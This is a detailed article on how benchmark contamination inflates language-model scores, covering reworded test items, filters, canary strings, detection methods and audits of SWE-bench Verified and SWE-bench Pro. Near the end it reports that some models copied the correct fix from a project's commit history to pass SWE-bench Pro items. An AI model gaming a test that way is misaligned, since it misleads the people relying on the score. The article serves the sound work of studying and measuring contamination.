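A model can also benefit from training on a reworded test question. The first problem in the GSM8K test is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, uses four for baking and sells the rest at $2 each. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a reworded version has the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consume" three of them. Training on the whole test set, reworded in this way, raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score on the original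 GSM8K from 28.7% to 95.3%.

Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, also raised the same model's score on the English original, from 54.8% to 80.9%. These gains are close to an upper limit because the models trained intensively on little except the reworded tests. The results seem to conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that rewording removes the benefit of exact copies. They probably differ because Llama 2, unlike the tiny models in Schaeffer's experiment, could already recognise two wordings as the same problem.

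Similar cases occur in real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found a Chinese instruction to sort a dictionary by value, followed by the code. This is the same task as one of the MBPP exercises.

Language models now produce much of this rewording, because developers use them to generate synthetic training data. A model asked for 10,000 programming exercises may reproduce benchmark items it was trained on, without anyone intending it. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

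Such data can contain a test question with a wrong solution. Olmo 3's training data includes a shortened version of a problem from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, in which Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. Alice wants to eat as many as possible, and Bob wants to keep her total down. The accompanying solution is wrong because its program picks the best outcome for Alice even on Bob's turns. Spiesberger and colleagues still count the shortened version as a duplicate of the original because they compare only the tasks.

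### How common soft contamination is

Soft contamination occurs when training data contains text that means the same as a test item but is worded differently. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for it in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its earlier training text. They used a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test item, they took the 100 texts with the closest embeddings from each of five datasets. A language model then judged whether each training text posed the same task, posed a broader task that included it, or supplied the main idea needed to solve it.

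By this standard, every MBPP exercise had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of 468 Codeforces problems. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries that a program and a language model generate from hidden chains of reasoning.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard the figures as lower bounds, since they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some real duplicates. But false matches add up quickly, because an item counts as duplicated if any one of its hundreds of candidates passes. If the judge wrongly accepted 1 unrelated text in 100, an item with 100 unrelated candidates would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. A second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many mistakes. The MBPP result is more reliable than the Codeforces result because the single closest text was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP exercises,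 compared with 28% of Codeforces problems.

The definition of a duplicate probably matters more. In 63% of the Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts pose different problems that share an algorithm. Only about 27% of the Codeforces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs restate the test problem, in nearly the same words, in different words, or in another human or programming language.

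One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a string. Its supposed duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but noticing this is arguably part of what the exercise tests. People would not normally call it cheating if a programmer solved the exercise by remembering a standard method.

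### From remembering an item to knowing its type

To measure the effect of training on duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on versions of half the items in each of three benchmarks. They then tested it on the original items from that half ("seen") and on the other half ("unseen"). The third benchmark, ZebraLogic, consists of logic-grid puzzles. In the table, the MuSR stories are the most heavily altered of three kinds of rewording, and the ZebraLogic puzzles are plain paraphrases.

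| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies: seen | Exact copies: unseen | Reworded: seen | Reworded: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, Olmo 3's score rose as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones, so the model had learned how to solve this kind of mystery and cannot have gained mainly by remembering particular answers. Its score on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning gains that extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. But the comparison is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout, and a test that is too hard for a model may not show a modest improvement.

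The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and Olmo 3's original training data already contained exact copies of about half of that test. Training on reworded MBPP answers raised the score on HumanEval, the comparison test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a general improvement in programming.

The MuSR gains may also come more from practice with this type of problem than from seeing duplicates of the test items. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the reasoning that Olmo 3 trained on, and the gains were smaller when a weaker model wrote it. Training on the most similar texts in Olmo 3's own data did not help, but none of those texts was a MuSR-like mystery. A fairer comparison would use newly invented mysteries of the same type, with reasoning also written by Claude Opus 4.5. If these helped just as much,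 overlap with the test items would not be the cause.

In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues used an amount of reworded test data meant to be realistic. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR stories, four for each of 125 items. After ten passes through the data, three different models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen items than models trained only on the ordinary examples. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained only on ordinary examples got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The share of reworded stories was based on MBPP, whose simple exercises have many natural duplicates, whereas the search had found none for MuSR. The experiment therefore shows that a fairly small share of such data can raise scores, but not that real training data has raised MuSR scores.

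In the same experiment, training on exact copies raised the scores of the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to between 99% and 100% on the items they had seen. On unseen items they scored 66% and 75%, about the same as after training on reworded stories. The models could thus recall the answers to particular items while also learning the general type of question.

Training a model on problems similar to those in a test is often legitimate. GSM8K includes a training set for this purpose, and a model trained on it should do better on the test. Nwadike and colleagues call it task contamination when such training examples enter a model's data before a test meant to measure how it handles an unfamiliar task. Developers can go further by training a model on questions from a benchmark's own generator or tuning it to the patterns of one test.

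A model that knows a test's usual form may do worse when the form changes. Qin and colleagues ran two coding models on 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Familiarity with the originals could explain the drops, but the changed versions may also have been harder, because a new requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong.

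### Filtering by matching words

Developers usually try to remove test items from training data by searching for shared *n*-grams, or sequences of *n* words. A program splits each test item into overlapping *n*-grams and removes training text that contains any of them. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI treated a shared sequence of 13 words as contamination in its GPT-3 report and a shared sequence of 50 characters as contamination in its GPT-4 report. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe, takes about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and drops a training example if it contains at least half of them.

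These filters are fast and catch plain copies, but they miss copies with simple rewording. The two versions of the duck problem share no run of more than four words, so none of the three rules would match them. Matching shorter runs would catch more rewording but also cause many false alarms. Yang and colleagues describe two different abstract algebra questions that share the same four options, each a combination of "True" and "False". A filter can match the options and wrongly treat the questions as copies.

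Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to the duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. This was a hard test because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, which presumably removed many easy cases. Many of the remaining pairs also shared only an algorithm, which word matching was not designed to detect.

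A better filter has to compare meanings. Yang and colleagues proposed using embeddings to find similar texts and having a strong language model check the closest matches. The later Olmo 3 search worked in much the same way. This takes more computation than matching words, and someone still has to decide how similar is too similar. Only one of the nine model reports that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, the one for Google's Gemini 2.5, mentions a filter based on meaning, and it gives no details.

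### Canary strings

Benchmark makers can also make their files easier to filter by adding a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. A developer can then search for the code and discard every document that contains it. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, put one in their files and asked people to include it when discussing the benchmark. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makers of other benchmarks then included the BIG-bench code in their own strings so that the same filter would catch their files too.

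The label works only if developers remove the documents that carry it. The post reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench string, as several earlier models could. It also reports that Google has confirmed that it uses other benchmark filters instead of removing documents by their canary strings. A model could have learned the string without seeing any test items, because the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, therefore goes too far when it concludes from Gemini 3's knowledge of the string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

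The absence of a canary string does not show that training data is free of test questions. The string marks a document, and people who copy one question into a forum post or a new dataset rarely copy the string too. A paraphrase written by a language model will normally lack it as well, so a developer who removes every marked document can still train on the questions.

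## Detecting contamination and measuring how much it inflates scores

Since filters let many test questions through, outsiders often have to look for contamination in a model's behaviour. Finding it doesn't tell them how far to distrust the score. Suppose a share *c* of a benchmark's items is contaminated, and a model solves the clean items at rate *p* and the contaminated ones at rate *q*. Its score is

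$$\text{score} = (1-c)\,p + c\,q$$

Suppose 30% of a test's questions are contaminated (*c* = 0.3), and a model correctly answers 60% of the clean questions (*p* = 0.6) and 90% of the contaminated ones (*q* = 0.9). Its score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. It would have scored 0.60 on a clean test, so contamination has added nine percentage points. In general, contamination adds *c*(*q* − *p*) to the score.

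The same nine points could come from a leak of 90% of the items that raises the success rate on each by only ten points. A model that already solves 97% of the items can gain at most three points, even if the whole test leaked. Detecting contamination is therefore a different task from measuring inflation. It concerns *c*, and often only whether *c* is above zero. Measuring inflation requires estimating how the model would have scored without the leak, which nobody can observe directly.

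The formula also assumes that leaked items are as hard as the rest and that the leak doesn't change *p*. The second assumption can fail. Training Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR mysteries raised its score just as much on the other half, so comparing the halves would have shown no inflation.

### Completing a truncated question

The simplest detection method is to show a model the start of a test question and see whether it supplies the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. One problem asks for how many positive integers *n* > 1 the number 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question and gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, continued with a different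 question.

When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the set and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. Llama's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. OpenAI has similarly probed models for leaked material from SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs.

The false-alarm rate of the completion test depends on where the tester cuts the question. With 80% of the text showing, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, and Llama completed three. Competition problems often end in stock phrases, which a model can guess. With 60% showing, neither model completed any. A tester therefore needs new problems as a control to measure the false-alarm rate.

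The method also misses a lot of contamination. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on reworded questions won't complete the originals. Chat models are also harder to test, because they tend to reply to a fragment instead of continuing it. Wu and colleagues avoided this by leaving out the usual chat formatting.

### The likelihood of the exact wording

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester who can read these probabilities can calculate the probability of a whole question. Text from the model's training data should get a higher probability than comparable new text. The hard part is finding comparable text, because some questions are more predictable than others even if the model has never seen them.

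One method, DPCC, counts the questions to which a model assigns a higher probability than to at least 90% of their altered versions, and flags the benchmark if these make up more than 85% of its questions. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested DPCC on Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math, whose developers say they trained on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. DPCC flagged none of the four combinations of model and training set. The highest share was 73%, for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH, while DeepSeek-Math on GSM8K reached only 5%. A lower threshold would have caught some of them, but for reworded questions the highest share was 19%.

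Likelihood signals may be even weaker in finished commercial models. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that they become much less informative at the scale of real pretraining. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites work by Tao and colleagues on how later training from human feedback erases them. Many developers of closed models also withhold the token probabilities that the method needs.

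### The order of the questions

Most benchmark files list their questions in an arbitrary order, and a model that never saw the file should find that order no more likely than a shuffled one. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They split the file into blocks of consecutive questions. For each block *i*, they calculate

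$$d_i = \log P(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log P(\text{shuffled orders})$$

For a clean model these differences average zero, so a clearly positive average is evidence that the model trained on the file. The tester can set the false-alarm rate in advance, for example at 5%. Using blocks also saves a lot of computation, because ranking the published order against 50 shuffles of the whole file could never give a *p*-value below 1 in 51, however well the model had memorized the order.

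To check the method, Oren and colleagues inserted ten test sets into 20 billion tokens of text, between 1 and 100 times each, and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the result. The method reliably detected test sets that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four public models, they found little evidence of widespread contamination.

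The guarantee holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If a file runs from easy questions to hard ones, an uncontaminated model may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. More importantly, the method detects only copies that keep the order. It would probably detect contamination in a model like ERNIE, which reproduced test questions in sequence, but not in one trained on the same questions in separate forum posts.

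### Putting another question in front

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDeC, another method based on token probabilities. CoDeC measures the probability a model assigns to a benchmark question, first alone and then with another question from the same benchmark placed before it. The added question usually raises the probability if the benchmark is unfamiliar, because it shows the model what style to expect, but if the model has memorised the benchmark, it adds little and can disrupt recall. The CoDeC score is the share of questions whose probability falls.

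CoDeC was tested on 13 models whose training data is public. It gave a dataset that a model had trained on a higher score than one it hadn't in about 99.9% of comparisons. Three methods based on plain likelihood did so in between 76% and 90% of comparisons.

This is impressive, but CoDeC seems to measure familiarity with a kind of text, whether or not the particular items leaked. Scores for the open model OLMo 7B settled near their final values after 10,000 of 477,000 training steps. By then the model had seen about 2% of its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the texts used to score it. In another experiment, training on some MMLU questions gave a model a high score on MMLU questions it had not seen. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data.

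CoDeC is therefore a promising check for soft contamination, but it estimates *c* poorly. It also needs comparison models, because varied datasets can score near 50% without any leak. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses CoDeC to audit the benchmarks on which it compares reasoning methods, averaging over five randomly chosen examples for each question.

### Taking away the written reasoning

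A model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to work it out, so Lan and colleagues make models answer immediately. With open models, they start the response with words that introduce the final answer, so the model can only fill it in. With closed models, they have to ask the model to give only the answer.

Some models can do short calculations without writing them down, so a correct immediate answer is weak evidence of contamination by itself. As a control, Lan and colleagues had a language model reword each question and change its numbers while keeping the steps the same. One original question describes a stack of six books that is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so each book has 160 pages. Its control describes a 15-inch stack of five notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, so each notebook has 270 pages. A model that can do the calculation without writing it down should do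 equally well on the original and the control.

The table gives the percentage of correct immediate answers. GSM1k is a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K, published after both models' training cutoffs.

| Model | Questions | In training data? | Original | Renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K training set | Yes | 29.7% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH training set | Yes | 37.3% | 20.4% |
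| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH training set | Yes | 49.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1k | No | 16.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1k | No | 23.3% | 22.2% |

The gaps appear only where the models had trained on the questions, and they remain after rewording. When Lan and colleagues reworded the MATH problems but kept the numbers, Qwen2.5-Math still answered 43.1% correctly. The method can therefore detect some soft contamination, which completion and exact likelihood tests mostly miss. It works best for questions whose numbers can be changed, and the new versions must be as hard as the originals. Human raters judged that they were for 93 of 100 GSM8K problems and 94 of 100 MATH problems.

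Lan and colleagues convert the *p*-value of each gap into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. This score mainly reflects how much evidence there is, although they describe it as a measure of how severe the contamination is. For one contaminated model, the gap was 10 points with both 50 and 1,000 questions, but the confidence was 0.58 with the smaller sample and 1.00 with the larger one.

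They also tested two closed models on MATH-500. GPT-4o's immediate answers were correct for 38.0% of the original questions and 32.9% of the renumbered versions, with a confidence of 0.98. For the newer GPT-5.1, the figures were 39.6% and 37.6%, with a confidence of 0.55. Lan and colleagues rightly decline to conclude anything about GPT-5.1's training data. With 500 questions, an observed gap of 2 points is compatible with no contamination, but also with a true gap as large as GPT-4o's.

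None of these gaps measures how much contamination inflates an ordinary benchmark score, because models normally write out their reasoning. When Lan and colleagues let Qwen2.5-Math reason in writing, it solved 95.8% of the GSM8K problems it had trained on and 96.2% of the renumbered ones. Contamination was certain, but it did not measurably raise the score. In the formula, *c* was close to 1, and *q* and *p* were about equal.

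### Scores before and after the cutoff

Another approach is to compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training cutoff. In their completion experiment, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of each problem. The model completed 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, 42.2% in a set from the AMC competitions and 20.0% in AIME 2024. It completed none in AIME 2025 or the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench.

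A question's age doesn't show that it leaked, however. The same model completed only 0.4% of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022.

Ordinary scores are harder to compare across dates than completions are, because one year's competition may be harder than the last. The question sets are also often small. If a model solves half of the 30 problems in each of two AIME years, the difference between its scores has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so a drop would have to be about 25 points to stand out from chance. A program or model can generate larger samples of questions from dated papers, but the tester still has to know the training cutoff and show that the old and new questions are equally hard.

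### Re-creating ImageNet

A matched fresh test addresses the problem of difficulty directly. Researchers write new items to the same specification as an old public set, then compare each model's scores on the two. In the best-known early attempt, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images from the photo site Flickr, the source of the originals, and followed the original selection procedure as closely as they could. They also built a new 2,000-image test for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

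Their main worry was overfitting through repeated testing, which can inflate scores even if no test item enters the training data. Researchers try many versions of a model on the same test and keep the one with the highest score, which is partly due to luck. Suppose that 100 versions would each get 80% of all possible questions right, and that their errors on a 1,000-item test are independent. Each score then has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the best of the 100 will typically score about 83%. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

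Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. To interpret such a drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts:

$$\text{drop} = \text{overfitting to the old test} + \text{effect of harder items} + \text{sampling error}$$

Sampling error was too small to explain the drops, since 10,000 images give a margin of about one point. The later, more accurate models lost slightly less than the earlier ones, whereas overfitting should have hurt them most, because their developers had the longest history of tuning on the test. AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that repeated testing could still have lowered every model's score by the same amount, but they thought harder images were a more likely cause.

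The researchers' own data show how sensitive the scores were to the choice of images. Human workers had judged whether each picture matched its label, and the researchers used the share who said yes to measure how easy the picture was. Compared with the original test, accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points when they matched the original set's distribution of shares, but rose by 2.1 points when they chose the pictures with the highest shares.

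The matching later turned out to be biased. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that each share was a noisy estimate because it came from only about ten workers. They compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads each time and look like perfect matches, even though they are fair.

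Similarly, the new pictures came from a pool with more poor examples than the original test, so a high share was more likely to be due to luck. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture, the average share was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. They estimated that the new test being accidentally harder explained all but 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop.

### A fresh copy of GSM8K

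*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to language models. Scale AI hired people to write 2,108 problems modelled on GSM8K, without help from any language model. The team discarded problems on which a second person reached a different answer and those that failed a quality audit. It then selected from the rest so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. The resulting private set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

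The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. With tests of this size, the difference between two scores of around 75% has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so chance can't explain a drop of 8, though it could explain many of the smaller ones. The drops were concentrated in certain families, including Microsoft's Phi and most Mistral models. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. Models with similar GSM8K scores could therefore score quite differently on GSM1k, whereas the ranking of models had stayed almost the same on the new ImageNet test.

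As with ImageNet, the new test might be harder than the original. To check, Zhang and colleagues had 14 people solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and they solved an average of 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Other people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Two models trained before GSM8K came out also showed little difference between the tests, but models that old solve too few of these problems for much of a gap to appear.

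The comparison between models is more convincing. Harder problems should lower the scores of all models of similar ability, but Zhang and colleagues found models with little or no drop at every level of performance. Some Claude models scored slightly higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Difficulty alone can't easily explain why one model loses 8 points while another with the same GSM8K score loses none.

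The drop still doesn't show that the test leaked. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions and compared it with the model's drop. The rank correlation was weak, at 0.36. Mistral's Mixtral-8x22b assigned the questions the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest, yet their drops were similar. Llemma, an open mathematics model, was trained on data known to include a few GSM8K problems, but its score hardly dropped. Developers could also have overfitted to GSM8K by collecting similar training problems or by choosing the version of a model that scored best on it.

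A large drop also doesn't mean that a model can't reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because the models were good enough to solve the problems without leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The later result for Qwen2.5-Math, which did equally well on familiar and renumbered problems once it could reason, fits this explanation.

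### When contamination distorts research

Contamination can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for correct answers, but several studies had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or wrong. Wu and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the same training did little for Llama 3.1 8B or made it worse. Either Qwen was good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training, or the training was bringing out answers the model had memorised.

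To separate the two explanations, the researchers needed problems that Qwen could not have seen. They wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from the whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, with 1,000 problems at each length. A random ten-step expression has a negligible chance of already being in the training data.

Exact answers to these problems often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer *a* and the correct answer *b*, the reward is essentially

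$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

If the correct answer is 10 and the model gives 10.4, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.78. Training used 700 problems, with 300 kept for checking, and was run once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step expressions. Correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

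Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main cause of the strange gains on MATH-500. Their completion results leave little doubt that Qwen2.5 had seen much of that test. The evidence that this caused the gains is weaker, because the control problems were not only new but also required different skills, long decimal calculations rather than competition math, and used a different reward rule. A better control would have been a large set of new competition problems with the usual reward.

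Part of the apparent improvement also came from adapting to the standard chat format, not from memory. The untrained model did badly when its questions came in that format and much better without it.

The mechanism they propose doesn't strictly require contamination either. The training method limits how far each update can move a token's probability, here to 20% up or down. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach the upper limit only at 1.02, which is impossible, so only the lower limit has any effect for such a token. On balance, random rewards then make likely tokens even likelier. This would strengthen a memorised answer, but it would equally strengthen a sound method the model already tended to use. The experiment is good evidence that researchers should check a training method on clean problems and on more than one family of models, as Wu and colleagues recommend.

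### What a negative result shows

Each method looks for particular traces, so a negative result counts only against the kind of contamination that would have left them.

| Method | Access needed | A negative result counts against | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a question | Text output | Copies the model can easily recite | Reworded copies |
| Likelihood of the wording | Token probabilities | Strong memory of the exact text | Reworded copies, or a signal lost in later training |
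| Order of questions | Token probabilities | Repeated copies of the whole file in order | Single, shuffled or reworded questions |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | Heavy training on similar text | A leak of a few items |
| Removing the reasoning | Text output and renumbered questions | Strong direct links from questions to answers | Leaks too weak to create such links |
| Before and after the cutoff | Scores and dates | Large inflation, if difficulty is equal | Inflation hidden by small samples or changes in difficulty |
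| Matched fresh test | Scores on new questions | Inflation larger than the margin of error | Leaks that don't raise the score |

The more often a method detects real contamination, the more a negative result lowers the probability of a leak. Suppose a tester starts with a 50% probability that a benchmark leaked, and uses a method that detects 60% of leaks and gives a false alarm for 5% of clean benchmarks. After a negative result, the probability of a leak is 0.5 × 0.4 divided by (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 30%. If any leak would consist of reworded questions and the method detects hardly any of those, the probability stays close to 50%.

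A negative result is most useful when it comes from a matched fresh test, because that test compares scores directly. If a model gets 95% on both GSM8K and GSM1k, the difference has a margin of error of about 2 points. If the two sets are equally hard, leaked answers can't have added much more than 2 points, whatever the training data contained. Equal scores don't rule out shallow generalisation, though, because practice on similar word problems would raise both.

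## Replacing, hiding and refreshing human-written tests

A fresh test matched to an older one exposes inflated scores only while its items are new to the models. To keep a benchmark useful for longer, its owners can replace the test, keep its items secret, or keep adding recent items. All three depend on a supply of new items that people have written or checked.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

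SWE-bench, a programming test from 2023, takes its items from 12 open-source Python projects. Someone reports a problem in a project as an "issue", and a programmer submits a code change that fixes it, usually with tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix itself. A grading program then runs tests that the model can't see. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that everything else still works. The model earns the point only if all the tests pass.

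Real software problems make realistic items, but the programmers had written their tests to check one particular fix, so other correct fixes could fail. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench items and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the total number of engineers at 93 and mentions an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the 500 items had errors.

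The best score on Verified then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test caused the slow progress, OpenAI picked 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these items had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

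The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited items, was that the tests required details the issue didn't mention. In one item, the task is to make a program that draws code diagrams read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features the issue didn't describe. An item from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests check three because the original programmer had fixed three at once.

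### The ceiling on Verified

Of the 138 audited items, 82 (59.4%) were faulty, or about 16% of the full set of 500. A model that solved every other item and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, which is 2.7 points lower, or about one and a half standard errors. The model with that score missed about 96 items, and the 82 faulty ones could account for most of them.

This calculation is rough. OpenAI audited only items that a strong model often failed, so it didn't estimate the share of faults in the whole set. o3 consistently solved the other 362 items, so they are evidently solvable, but some of their tests may accept bad fixes. The 82 items also aren't strictly impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, a model that solved them and every sound item would score 89.8%. Therefore,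 83.6% is a ceiling for a model that can neither guess nor recall the hidden requirements.

GPT-5.2 seems to have recalled some of them. One item from Django, a web framework, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the statement that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every item for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 could see the reference fix, so a judge model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the problem for some items, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only an item's ID.

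These results are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers. They don't show how much this raised the scores, because OpenAI doesn't say how many items were affected. OpenAI's statement that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the test is plausible but goes beyond what the audit shows. The source of the leak is also uncertain. The fixes are part of each project's public code, so a model can learn them without training on a SWE-bench file. Filtering out every copy of the benchmark would still leave the fixes in the training data, and few developers would want to remove Django itself from a programming model's training data.

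### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from other projects. The same questioning had revealed fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete reference fix. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

By then the best score on Pro's 731 public items had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 items. AI agents examined these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the test. Teams of five engineers reviewed the same items and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the items the filter had passed, so the true number may be higher.

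Like Verified, Pro drew on the history of software projects, and many of its items had the same faults. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two. Other items were too easy because their tests barely checked the requested feature and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

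The best score, 80.3%, is suspiciously high for a test with so many broken items. At that score, the model passed 587 items. The agents counted only 531 sound items, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, and lenient tests can explain about 30 of those. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105 broken items, and lenient tests can explain about 69. That leaves roughly 26 passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', on items whose faults should have made them harder.

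Some of these passes may come from good guesses and others from copying. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro in June because some models copied the correct fix from the project's commit history, a record of code changes that can include later ones. Testers can correct this fault in the test set-up, as Epoch AI does by deleting the later history before it runs Verified.

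Replacing Pro with DeepSWE also changed the ranking on Artificial Analysis's coding index. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, passing Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73, although neither system had changed.

Verified was in use for about 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it, and OpenAI recommended Pro as its replacement for about five months. OpenAI did not name a third test, but asked for new benchmarks written for the purpose by experienced developers. These should avoid many of the faults of borrowed items, but they cost more.

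### Hidden items in ARC-AGI

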